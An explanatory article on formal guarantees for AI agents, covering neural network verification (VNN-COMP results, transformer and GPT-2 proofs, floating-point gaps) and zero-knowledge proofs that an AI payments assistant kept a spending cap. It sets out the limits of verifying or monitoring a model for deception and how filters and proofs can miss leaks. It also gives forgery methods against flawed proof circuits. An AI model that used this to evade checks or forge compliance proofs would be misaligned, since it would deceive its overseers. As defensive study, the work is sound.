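The unspent allowance under the payments assistant's spending cap works a little like a robot's distance from an obstacle. After the assistant has paid 430, 70 is left, and refusing a transfer keeps it at 70. The rule about personal data has no such quantity. A robot approaches an obstacle gradually and at a measurable speed, so there is a last moment at which braking still works. An email discloses all its contents in one step, and the assistant cannot take them back afterwards.

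For an email assistant, the closest equivalent to braking is refusing to send, which is enough to enforce a rule that only forbids certain emails. But stopping halfway through a task can leave the user worse off, whereas a robot that has stopped among stationary obstacles will stay safe. Suppose the assistant has cancelled a customer's old insurance, and the engine then blocks the email accepting the new policy because the email contains a date of birth. The customer is now uninsured, even though the assistant has broken no rule. Proving that refusal is safe in general would require a reliable model of what insurers, landlords and everyone else do when a message doesn't arrive.

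*GURU* applies Simplex to AI agents in engineering work, where the fallback can be a validated numerical solver or an algorithm that keeps aircraft apart. But nobody has a verified program that can write the right email in place of the assistant. The practical substitute is to hold the message for a person to review, which is safe only if the message can wait.

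## What can be proved about a neural network itself?

An assistant that writes emails has nothing like a robot's brakes, so a proof about the model itself would be especially useful. Such proofs exist for some networks, including the aircraft controllers that Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer analysed. Nearly all of them answer the same question: does the output satisfy a certain condition for every input in a certain region? For a network $f$, a region $D$ and a set $S$ of acceptable outputs, the claim is

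$$\forall x \in D:\; f(x) \in S$$

Since $D$ usually contains far more inputs than anyone could test, verification tools calculate with whole sets of inputs at once.

### Bounding a network with two units

A neural network consists of simple units. The commonest kind in this field is the *ReLU*, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, each between −1 and 1, and the output

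$$f(x,y) = \text{ReLU}(x+y) + \text{ReLU}(x-y)$$

Suppose someone wants to prove that the output is at most 3. The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Both $x+y$ and $x-y$ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit returns something between 0 and 2, and the output lies between 0 and 4. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim, because the method doesn't account for both units using the same $x$ and $y$. An output of 4 would require $y$ to be 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second.

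This method is *interval bound propagation*, the simplest form of *abstract interpretation*, which replaces exact values with a rougher description that always includes them. The description may also include impossible values, so a failed proof doesn't mean the claim is false. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such techniques "can make stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations".

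A better description keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. For $z$ between −2 and 2, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is never above the straight line $z/2 + 1$. Using this line for both units gives

$$f(x,y) \le \left(\frac{x+y}{2}+1\right) + \left(\frac{x-y}{2}+1\right) = x + 2 \le 3$$

The $y$ terms cancel, which proves the claim. But these linear bounds can't prove that the output is at most 2.5. To prove that, a tool has to split the problem into cases, according to whether each unit is on (has a positive input) or off.

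| First unit | Second unit | Output | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $2x$ | 2 |
| on | off | $x+y$ | 2 |
| off | on | $x-y$ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2. Within each case the network is just a linear formula, which is easy to maximise.

*Branch and bound* combines the two ideas by splitting a case only when quickly computed bounds are too loose to settle it. If the first unit is off, the output is at most 2 whatever the second unit does, so the tool doesn't split that case further. If the first unit is on, the linear bound is still 3, so the tool has to split on the second unit. It finishes with three cases instead of four. A tool can also split the input region. Interval bounds alone prove "at most 3" if the tool treats $x \le 0$ as one piece and divides the rest at $y = 0$. Splitting the input region works well for a network with five inputs, but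 poorly for one that takes images, which have thousands.

All these methods are *sound*, meaning they never accept a false claim, at least when the arithmetic is exact. A method is *complete* if it can also prove every true claim. Interval bounds are not complete, but branch and bound can be, given enough time.

### Why the number of cases can double with each unit

Every unit is either on or off, so a network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units. Better methods usually avoid most of these cases, but probably no method can always do so. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A violating input is easy to check once found, but no known algorithm can quickly find one, or rule one out, for every network, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm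 exists.

A benchmark from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, illustrates the reason. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how Edoardo Manino turned logic puzzles into networks. Each input stands for a yes-or-no variable, and the network gives a certain output exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. A fast method for verifying any network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and every other problem in the class NP as well.

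NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many cases are much easier. Four tools solved all 100 of Manino's puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. Katz and colleagues tested their method, Reluplex, on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had trained 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, to replace a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes. Each network takes five measurements of distance, angle and speed, and scores five possible advisories: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side. Reluplex proved one property for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. This was far less work than checking $2^{300}$ cases, because Reluplex often needed to split on only about a tenth of the units.

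Reluplex also found an input for which one network wrongly advised a turn. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the specification had not allowed for that.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

Three tools in the 2026 competition answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. An answer is either a proof that the property holds or an input that violates it.

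Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition grew to 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 questions in total. The organisers ran every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It answered 3,164 questions (93.8%), proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 violations. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. PyRAT answered 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637.

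| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit | Questions | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filters | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 123 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 45 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 160 |
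| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 18 |

The number of parameters (learned weights) in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network in the competition with 138 million parameters, though some of these properties allowed a change to only one pixel. The same tool failed on 77 of the 200 questions about the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. For the traffic signs, all 36 answers were violations, and no tool proved any property.

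The 93.8% doesn't measure the chance of success on a new network. Nearly a third of the questions concern the tiny text filters, and without them the winner's share is 90.9%. The questions are also a selected set. Competing teams proposed many of them, and some teams removed those that a simple method could already answer, which makes the test harder. But people tend to propose networks they expect the tools to handle.

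### When a tool is wrong

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer. Wrong answers include claims of a violation without a valid counterexample, which probably account for most of the 955 errors by Agate, an early prototype with a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 errors, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10, so a tool scores better by giving no answer than by guessing.

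These are only the errors that came to light. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they notice a false "proved" only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, reported that 204 properties held, but it can't prove anything, as its author acknowledges, because it only samples inputs and searches near the extreme outputs. The organisers marked two of its answers wrong. The others may all be correct, but SobolBox hasn't proved them.

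Two of the benchmarks reduce this problem, because Manino's puzzles have known answers and SoundnessBench contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's single error came on SoundnessBench. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, the whole tool belongs in the trusted base.

### Transformers and language models

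Language models are transformers, in which a step called *attention* determines how much each part of the input influences the others. This step multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and straight lines fit such products poorly. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose adjustable linear bounds that fit these products better.

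The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their makers replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. A language model with 700 billion parameters is about ten million times larger. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but there is no good way to confirm this. The benchmark's makers removed most questions with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" every time might not be caught. ACT made errors on other benchmarks.

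Memory is another obstacle. Standard tools have to fit the network's weights and the coefficients of all the bounds in a single processor's memory, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). The paper adapts methods used to train large models so that the work can be spread over several processors. This helps with larger networks, but the bounds still get looser from layer to layer.

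*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) probably reports the largest attempt to prove something about a language model's actual output. The researchers tried to prove that the most likely next token of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, stays the same under small changes to the input. Each input was only eight tokens (words or parts of words) long. They succeeded for 20 of 50 inputs when they considered the whole vocabulary, and for 45 when they considered only the 20 most likely tokens.

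A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Zhang and colleagues varied these numbers by only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the result doesn't cover replacing even one word with another. It also isn't strictly a proof, because they estimated one error term by sampling and doubled the estimate for safety. They searched for counterexamples and found none.

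*Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes formal certificates that a model's predictions stay fair under changes people might really make, such as replacing a word with a synonym. But nobody has come close to proving a useful property of a current large language model for every input. *BEAVER* (2025), described below, notes that sound verification of such models "is generally considered infeasible due to model scale".

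### The network that actually runs

Even a correct proof may concern a slightly different network from the one in use. Most tools analyze a network that calculates with real numbers, but computers use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Because of this rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors do many additions in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs they process together. It can even vary between runs.

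In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A theoretically sound tool gives correct bounds for the real-number network. A practically sound tool gives bounds that include every output the deployed network could produce. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, and that this affects interval bounds as well as the more advanced methods. They also built networks that behave well in some computing environments and badly in others, and tested eight well-known tools on them. Every tool missed the bad behaviour in at least some of the networks.

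Verifying a network with exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network rounds its calculations and can behave differently from the one verified. It would help to fix the precision and order of operations in the deployed system and have the verification tool follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues don't offer such a tool, and they suspect that covering every possible order is computationally very hard. Fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, is another option.

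Szász and colleagues designed their networks to fool the tools, but rounding usually changes an ordinary network's output only slightly. If a proof shows that the right answer wins by a wide margin, rounding is unlikely to matter. Rounding is more dangerous when the margin is tiny or the network comes from somebody with a reason to hide something. In either case, the hardware and software libraries belong in the trusted base, and a proof might no longer apply after a provider moves its model to new processors.

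The competition has the same difficulty with counterexamples. In 2026 the organisers ran each one in a fixed software environment. If an output missed the violation threshold by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers didn't use that counterexample to penalise other tools. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer in such borderline cases depends on the implementation.

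### Regions that suit aircraft but not honesty

A typical claim about an image classifier is that its answer stays the same if each pixel's brightness changes by at most 1 on a scale of 255. This is called *local robustness*, and a proof of it is a *robustness certificate*. The region is a small box around one image. People can't see the difference between the images in the box, so the obvious condition on the output is that they all get the same label. The boxes can be extremely small. For example, one competition benchmark concerns a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

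Proofs about the aircraft networks can cover much larger regions of inputs. "The other aircraft is near and approaching from the left" corresponds to a range of values for each of five measurements, and "advise a strong right turn" corresponds to a comparison of five scores. A few such regions can cover all encounters of one kind.

"The assistant does not deceive its user" has neither a suitable region nor a suitable condition. The claim would have to cover every conversation, not just small variations on one message, and similar conversations can require different answers. For example, adding the word "not" to an instruction reverses what the assistant should do. There are also points between the embeddings of two words that correspond to no word. Global claims are also much harder to prove than local ones. Katz and colleagues considered a robustness property that covers all inputs at once,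 but they could prove it only for small networks.

The condition on the output is an even bigger problem, because formal verification has to start from a specification and nobody has one for deception. Suppose the assistant writes, "I have paid the landlord." Whether this is true depends on the bank's records, and whether it is deceptive also depends on what information the assistant had and perhaps on what it was trying to achieve. The same words can be honest in one situation and deceptive in another, so no fixed set $S$ of acceptable outputs can separate the two.

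One way around this is to add a second network that scores the first one's output, then verify the two together. In one of the competition's benchmarks, one network generates road scenes with a car at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The tools prove that the estimated distance stays close to the requested one. If the second network misjudges distances, the proof is still valid but the pictures are wrong. A network that scored answers for deception would raise the same problem, and its errors would be much harder to detect.

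### Training networks to be easier to verify

Developers can respond to the problem of scale by choosing networks that suit the tools. *Certified training* penalises a network for loose bounds as well as wrong answers, so that simple methods work better on the finished network. The 2021 textbook describes results that give this approach some theoretical support, showing that suitable networks exist for which even interval bounds are accurate. But the known construction probably needs a network that grows exponentially with the size of the input domain.

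In practice, certified training lowers accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen contributed six networks trained this way to the 2026 competition. The best of those trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, had a *certified accuracy* of 66.0% for brightness changes of up to 2 out of 255. This means that for 66.0% of the test images, the network's answer was correct and α,β-CROWN proved that no such change alters it. Without any changes, the network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, whereas ordinary networks classify well over 90% correctly. For changes of up to 8 out of 255, the best certified accuracy was 35.5%.

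These networks can also be hard to verify. A wider version of the first network was right more often (85.4%), but its certified accuracy was lower (60.3%). The tool ran out of time on 14% of the images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. With more time, it might have certified some of them.

Certified training makes it easier to prove a property that somebody has already stated. It can't supply the missing definition of deception, and no one has shown that it works for a large language model.

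### Accepting a probability instead

Another approach is to bound the probability of harm instead of seeking a guarantee about every input. If a model of any size causes no harm in $n$ independent tests, its true rate of harm is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. But showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million tests without harm, and at that rate an assistant that handles a million messages a day could still cause harm almost daily. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) develops more efficient methods for bounding the probability of such rare outputs. Two tools in the competition, NNV and n2v, also offer statistical methods for networks that are too large for their exact methods.

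*BEAVER* obtains a bound without random sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so software can calculate the exact probability of any answer to a prompt. It can explore answers one token at a time and add up their probabilities. If the answers found to be safe total 90% and those found to be harmful total 2%, the other 8% is unexplored, so the probability of a harmful answer is between 2% and 10%. The interval shrinks as the search continues, and it is valid whenever the user stops.

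This is a proof about a language model, but it covers only the prompts that somebody has checked. It also needs an exact test of whether an answer is harmful. Sampling can cover many prompts, but its guarantee, like that of Ray's conformal certificates, fails once an attacker chooses the prompts.

### Verifying a smaller part

The most practical approach may be to verify a small component and leave the rest of the model unproved. Zhang and colleagues did this with *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that each pick out certain earlier tokens. They examined two heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier research had identified as detecting repeated words. For one head, they proved that very small changes to the input would not shift its attention to a different token in any of the 60 test sentences. Their method could prove this for the other head in only one sentence. Unlike their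 result about the next token, this result doesn't depend on sampling.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) goes further and substitutes a short symbolic program for a mechanism in GPT-2 that handles quotation marks. It also adjusts the rest of the model so that it can't bypass the program. The modified model's mechanism provably agrees with the program on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. In the paper's words, this "does not verify unmodified GPT-2".

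A small network can also filter for a large model, much as the monitors for vehicles make a proof about the main controller unnecessary. The competition included two such text filters, one that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot and one that recognises medical questions. For each test sentence, the benchmark includes variations with typing errors, changed words and new phrasing. A language model converted each variation into 30 numbers, and the region to be checked is the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. For 418 of the 1,080 boxes, the tools proved that the filter classifies every point correctly. In each of the other 662, they found a point that the filter gets wrong, although that point may not correspond to any real sentence.

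A company could use a filter like this for the payments assistant's rule about personal data. The company could prove that the filter flags everything in a box around each known example of a leak. The proof would not cover the language model that turns emails into numbers, and a leak worded in an unexpected way could fall outside every box.

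## How does a zero-knowledge proof show that a rule was kept?

An auditor who isn't allowed to read the payment records can't see the amounts, 430 and 60, to add them up, and without other evidence has to trust the bank's claim that the total is within the cap. In a zero-knowledge proof, the bank is the prover, the auditor is the verifier, and the statement to be proved is that the hidden amounts add up to at most 500.

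Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, gives the three properties that such a proof must have:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept, however dishonestly it behaves.
- *Zero knowledge*: the verifier could have produced everything it sees by itself, without the hidden data, so it learns only that the statement is true.

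Completeness and soundness allow a negligible chance of error. Handing over the bank statements would be complete and sound, but not zero-knowledge. A bare assurance that the bank complied would reveal nothing else, but it wouldn't be sound.

### Fixing the amounts without showing them

The bank first has to commit to the amounts, or it could change them later to suit the proof. A *Pedersen commitment* to an amount $v$ is

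$$C = vG + rH$$

Here $G$ and $H$ are public points on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. The term $vG$ is the sum of $v$ copies of $G$, and $r$ is a random number that the bank keeps secret.

The commitment is *hiding* because, for every possible amount, exactly one $r$ gives the same $C$. So the auditor can't tell whether the amount is 400 or 3, even with unlimited computing power.

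It is *binding* because the bank can't open $C$ as a different amount $v'$ without finding an $r'$ such that

$$(v - v')G = (r' - r)H$$

That would reveal the number that $G$ must be multiplied by to give $H$. Finding this number is the *discrete logarithm* problem, which is assumed to be infeasible on a well-chosen curve. Binding therefore depends on the prover having limited computing power, while hiding does not.

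Pedersen commitments are also *additive*, which means that the sum of two commitments is a commitment to the sum of the amounts. Suppose the bank has given the auditor commitments to the payments of 400 and 30, and now sends a commitment to the proposed payment of 60. The auditor adds the three commitments and subtracts the result from $500G$. This gives a commitment to 10, the unspent allowance, although the auditor doesn't know that number or the payments. If the proposed payment is 80, the same calculation gives a commitment to −10, so the bank also has to prove that the hidden allowance is not negative.

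### Turning logic into algebra

General proof systems work with polynomial equations, so somebody has to translate the rule into a circuit. Gabbay gives a short dictionary in which zero means true and any positive number means false:

| Logic | Algebra |
|---|---|
| $a = b$ | $(a-b)^2$ |
| $P$ and $Q$ | $P + Q$ |
| $P$ or $Q$ | $P \times Q$ |

Suppose the landlord is recipient 7 and the plumber is recipient 9. "The recipient is 7 and the amount is 60" becomes $(k-7)^2 + (v-60)^2$, which is 0 for the right payment and 400 if the amount is 80 instead. "The recipient is 7 or 9" becomes $(k-7)^2(k-9)^2$. "For every payment" works like a long "and", with one term for each payment.

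Gabbay proves that the translation is correct over the rational numbers. Squares of rational numbers are never negative, so a sum of them is zero only if every term is zero.

Most cryptographic proof systems, however, calculate in a *finite field*, usually the whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$, where numbers wrap around and "negative" has no meaning. Modulo 5, for example, $1^2 + 2^2 = 5 = 0$, so the translation of "$x = 0$ and $y = 0$" would count as true for $x = 1$ and $y = 2$. A larger prime doesn't help, because modulo any prime, some sum of two or three non-zero squares is zero.

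"Or" still works, since a product in a finite field is zero only if one of its factors is. For "and", practical systems keep the equations separate, then combine them with random weights that the prover can't predict. In the example modulo 5, the two values that should be zero are 1 and 2. With a random weight $\rho$, the combination is $1 + 2\rho$, which is zero only for $\rho = 2$, so the false claim passes one time in five. With a prime near $2^{252}$ and a thousand equations weighted by successive powers of $\rho$, the chance of a false claim passing is below $1000/2^{252}$. Gabbay chose squares to keep the explanation short and expects a practical compiler to use other encodings. Another option is a system designed for proofs about integers, such as Zinc.

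The dictionary doesn't cover "not equal". *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security flaws in zkSNARKs, describes the usual trick. To show that $X$ is not zero, the prover supplies another hidden number $u$, and the circuit requires $Xu = 1$. Such a $u$ exists for every number in the field except zero. If $X$ is the recipient's number minus that of a blocked account, this proves that the payment did not go to the blocked account.

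The spending cap needs "at most", which takes more work to turn into equations. Gabbay defines a comparison as 0 if it holds and 1 if it doesn't, and leaves the compiler to find the equations for it.

### Writing the unspent allowance in nine bits

Nine binary digits can represent any whole number from 0 to 511. Let $s$ be the total so far, $v$ the new payment and $b_0$ to $b_8$ the hidden bits. The circuit has ten equations:

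$$b_i(b_i - 1) = 0 \quad \text{for } i = 0, \dots, 8$$

$$500 - s - v = b_0 + 2b_1 + 4b_2 + \dots + 256b_8$$

Each of the first nine equations forces a bit to be 0 or 1, and the last makes the bits equal the unspent allowance when read as a binary number. For the payment of 60, the unspent allowance is 10, or 8 + 2, so the bank satisfies all ten equations by setting $b_3$ and $b_1$ to 1 and the rest to 0.

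For the payment of 80, the left side is −10. In the field this is $p - 10$, a number with 76 digits if $p$ is near $2^{252}$. Nine bits can represent at most 511, so no choice of bits satisfies the equations. A proof that a hidden number lies within given limits is called a *range proof*.

The amounts need range proofs of their own. Otherwise the bank could add an invented payment of −10 to the record, and 430 + 80 − 10 would come to 500.

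The bits must stay hidden too, because the auditor could work out the 10 from them, so the bank commits to each bit separately. The auditor multiplies these commitments by 1, 2, 4 and so on, adds them up, and subtracts the total from the commitment to the allowance. If the bank has been honest, the difference is a commitment to 0.

### From a random challenge to a hash

A commitment to 0 has no $G$ in it, so it has the form $D = rH$. The bank can show that it knows $r$, without revealing it, by using a protocol due to Schnorr:

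1. The bank picks a random $w$ and sends $A = wH$.
2. The auditor replies with a random challenge $e$.
3. The bank sends $z = w + er$.
4. The auditor checks that $zH = A + eD$.

Completeness follows by substitution, because $zH = wH + erH$. For soundness, suppose the bank could answer two different challenges, $e$ and $e'$, after sending the same $A$. Subtracting one check from the other gives $(z - z')H = (e - e')D$, so the bank could calculate

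$$r = \frac{z - z'}{e - e'}$$

If $D$ contained some $G$, knowing this $r$ would solve the discrete logarithm problem for $G$ and $H$. A cheating bank can therefore answer at most one challenge for each $A$, and it would have to guess that challenge in advance.

The proof is zero-knowledge because the auditor could fake the exchange alone, by picking $z$ and $e$ first and then calculating $A = zH - eD$. The fake has the same statistical distribution as a real exchange with a random challenge, so the real one can't reveal anything about $r$. The two differ only in order, because in a real exchange the bank has to send $A$ before it knows $e$.

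The same trick lets the bank prove that a bit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. If the bit is 0, its commitment $B$ is a multiple of $H$. If the bit is 1, $B - G$ is a multiple of $H$. The bank proves the true case properly and fakes the other with a challenge it picked beforehand. The two challenges must add up to the one the auditor sent, so the bank can fake only one case.

So far the auditor has to be online to send challenges, and a transcript wouldn't convince anyone else, since the two sides could have faked it together. The *Fiat–Shamir* method solves both problems by replacing the auditor's challenge with a hash, a short value that a fixed function computes from the statement, $A$ and the context. Changing $A$ changes the challenge unpredictably, so the bank can't pick a challenge first and then choose $A$ to fit it. The bank can then send a single message that a regulator can check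 years later.

The hash has to cover the whole statement. Suppose a programmer leaves out $D$. The bank can then choose $A = aG + wH$, compute the challenge $e$, pick any $z$, and only then work out a commitment to fit:

$$D = \frac{zH - A}{e}$$

The check passes by construction, but $D$ hides $-a/e$ instead of 0. Gopalakrishna also includes the order's reference and a one-time number in the hash, so that nobody can reuse the proof for another transaction.

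### Bulletproofs, pairings and hashes

A proof that treats each bit separately grows in proportion to the number of bits. *Bulletproofs* shortens the proof by repeatedly folding the list of values in half, so doubling the number of bits adds only two elements. In the version Gopalakrishna uses, a proof for $n$ bits has $2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 9$ elements of 32 bytes each, which comes to 544 bytes for nine bits and 672 bytes for 64. One proof covering sixteen 64-bit values takes 928 bytes, compared with 10,752 bytes for sixteen separate proofs.

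Bulletproofs suit a small statement like the cap, but they are slow to check for large circuits because checking time grows in proportion to the circuit's size. By strict definitions, this means they are not zkSNARKs. Two other families of proofs are much quicker to check.

*Pairing-based* zkSNARKs use special curves with an extra operation, the pairing, which lets a verifier check multiplication of hidden numbers as well as addition. The best known are Groth16 and the usual version of Plonk. Both need a *trusted setup*, in which somebody picks a secret random number, publishes certain points calculated from it, and destroys the number. The secret acts as a challenge fixed in advance, which the prover can use but not read. Anyone who keeps a copy can forge proofs, for the same reason that a bank could cheat if it knew Schnorr's challenge in advance. Projects usually split the setup among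 many people, so that a forger would need everyone's secret.

*Hash-based* zkSNARKs, which include STARKs, need no such secret. The prover encodes the whole calculation as values of polynomials and commits to them with hashes. The verifier then checks the values at a few random positions. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so an error anywhere in the calculation changes the values at almost every position, and a small sample is enough to find it.

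| System | Trusted setup | Typical proof size | Soundness depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | none | 544–672 bytes for one range | discrete logarithms, hash |
| Groth16 | one per circuit | under 200 bytes | pairing-friendly curve, destroyed secret |
| Plonk with pairings | one for many circuits | under a kilobyte | pairing-friendly curve, destroyed secret, hash |
| Hash-based | none | tens to hundreds of kilobytes | hash |

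Developers also combine proof systems. Chaliasos and colleagues describe how Polygon ZK-EVM makes a hash-based proof and then uses Groth16 to prove that proof is valid. The final proof is short and takes little computation to check, but it again depends on Groth16's setup.

### A valid proof of a payment over the cap

Suppose the programmer who writes the cap circuit forgets one equation, $b_0(b_0 - 1) = 0$. The bank pays 80, so the allowance is −10. It sets $b_0$ to −10, which in the field means $p - 10$, and all the other bits to 0. The eight remaining bit equations hold, and so does the sum:

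$$500 - 430 - 80 = -10 = b_0$$

The proof verifies, although the landlord has received 510. The bank could now prove that any total is within the cap. The cryptography still works, because the bank does know numbers that satisfy the circuit's nine equations, but those equations don't express the rule.

Ordinary testing can easily miss this gap because the bank's own software computes the bits correctly. With that software, a payment of 60 produces a valid proof and a payment of 80 does not. Only a prover that runs different software can exploit the gap. Programmers call such a circuit *under-constrained*.

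Under-constrained circuits are also the most common flaw that Chaliasos and colleagues found. They collected 141 vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2024, mostly from professional audits. Of these, 99 were in circuits, and 95 of those were cases of under-constraint. Across the whole collection, 124 flaws affected soundness, 14 completeness and only 3 zero knowledge. The largest group of circuit flaws, 34, came from translating the logic incorrectly. In another 25, the circuit failed to restrict its inputs, as the cap circuit would if it allowed negative payments. In 14, the software computed a value that the circuit never checked. Eight came from numbers wrapping around in the field.

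These figures cover serious flaws that auditors and researchers reported, so they don't measure how many circuits in use are faulty. Many of the reports didn't include a working attack. At the time, Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no malicious attack on such a system, though they noted that an attack on a system that hides its data could be hard to notice.

In February 2026, somebody drained about 5,000 dollars from Veil, a service for private cryptocurrency payments. zkSecurity, a firm that audits zero-knowledge software, calls this the first known malicious exploit of a live zero-knowledge protocol. According to Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026), a similar service called FoomCash lost 2.26 million dollars through the same mistake before well-meaning hackers stepped in.

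The mistake was in the setup of Groth16. A proof consists of three points, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and the verifier checks

$$A \cdot B = \alpha \cdot \beta + L \cdot \gamma + C \cdot \delta$$

The dot stands for a pairing, $L$ is a point that the verifier calculates from the public statement, and the Greek letters are public constants from the setup. In both services, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ were the same point, so a forger could choose $A = \alpha$, $B = \beta$ and $C = -L$. The last two terms then cancel, and the equation holds for every statement, true or false.

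Other flaws in 2026 also came from trusting the prover too much. The cryptocurrency Dusk used Plonk in its software, and *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* (2026) found that the verifier took four values from the proof without checking them against the trusted commitments. A forger could have created unlimited coins. In July, *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reported a similar flaw in OpenVM, a zkVM (a system whose circuit represents a processor, so that it can prove runs of ordinary programs). Chaliasos and Pham's AI auditing tool found that one library accepted a value from the prover without a necessary check, so a forger could prove any equation between pairings, even a false one. People on their team confirmed the flaw, and OpenVM has fixed it. Only programs that used this library were at risk.

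### What Fiat–Shamir and formal proofs leave open

Errors in Fiat–Shamir have a long history. Chaliasos and colleagues trace one family of them, "Frozen Heart", to incomplete descriptions in the original papers on several proof systems. Programmers who followed those descriptions left parts of the statement out of the hash, which allows the kind of forgery described above.

In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that Fiat–Shamir can fail even when implemented without any such error. Its security proofs usually treat the hash as if it were truly random, but a real hash function is a fixed program that an attacker can study. The result applies to proofs built on GKR, a protocol that works through a circuit layer by layer. For every hash function, a circuit can be designed for which the verifier accepts a false statement. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis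 of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect practical attacks from it, because the circuits are so contrived. Ten equations about a spending cap contain no such circuit. The risk would be greater if the prover could supply its own large circuit, so the auditor should at least insist on choosing or inspecting it.

Formal verification can deal with some of these problems. For the cap, a proof assistant could check the theorem that whenever all the equations hold and the amounts are in range, the total is at most 500. The proof is short, and anyone who had left out the equation for $b_0$ would find that the theorem is false. Gabbay notes that in 2021 researchers used Lean to verify how Cairo, another system for proving program runs, represents a run as equations. Without such verification, the compiler that turns a rule into a circuit belongs in the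 trusted base, along with the proof system's parameters.

*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) verifies a different part. It concerns proofs that a large table, such as a list of balances, was updated correctly when a tree of hashes commits to its contents. A computer has checked the core of the argument that the protocol is sound. The theorem covers the interactive version, in which the verifier picks its challenges at random, but not the Fiat–Shamir version that actually runs. It also assumes that the verifier has the input itself, whereas an auditor has only a commitment to it. Applying the theorem to the running software also requires trusting the library's arithmetic and hash function, the compiler and the operating system.

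### The warnings of December 2026

Even if the circuit and the software are correct, the proof is sound only if the mathematical problem it relies on is hard to solve. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

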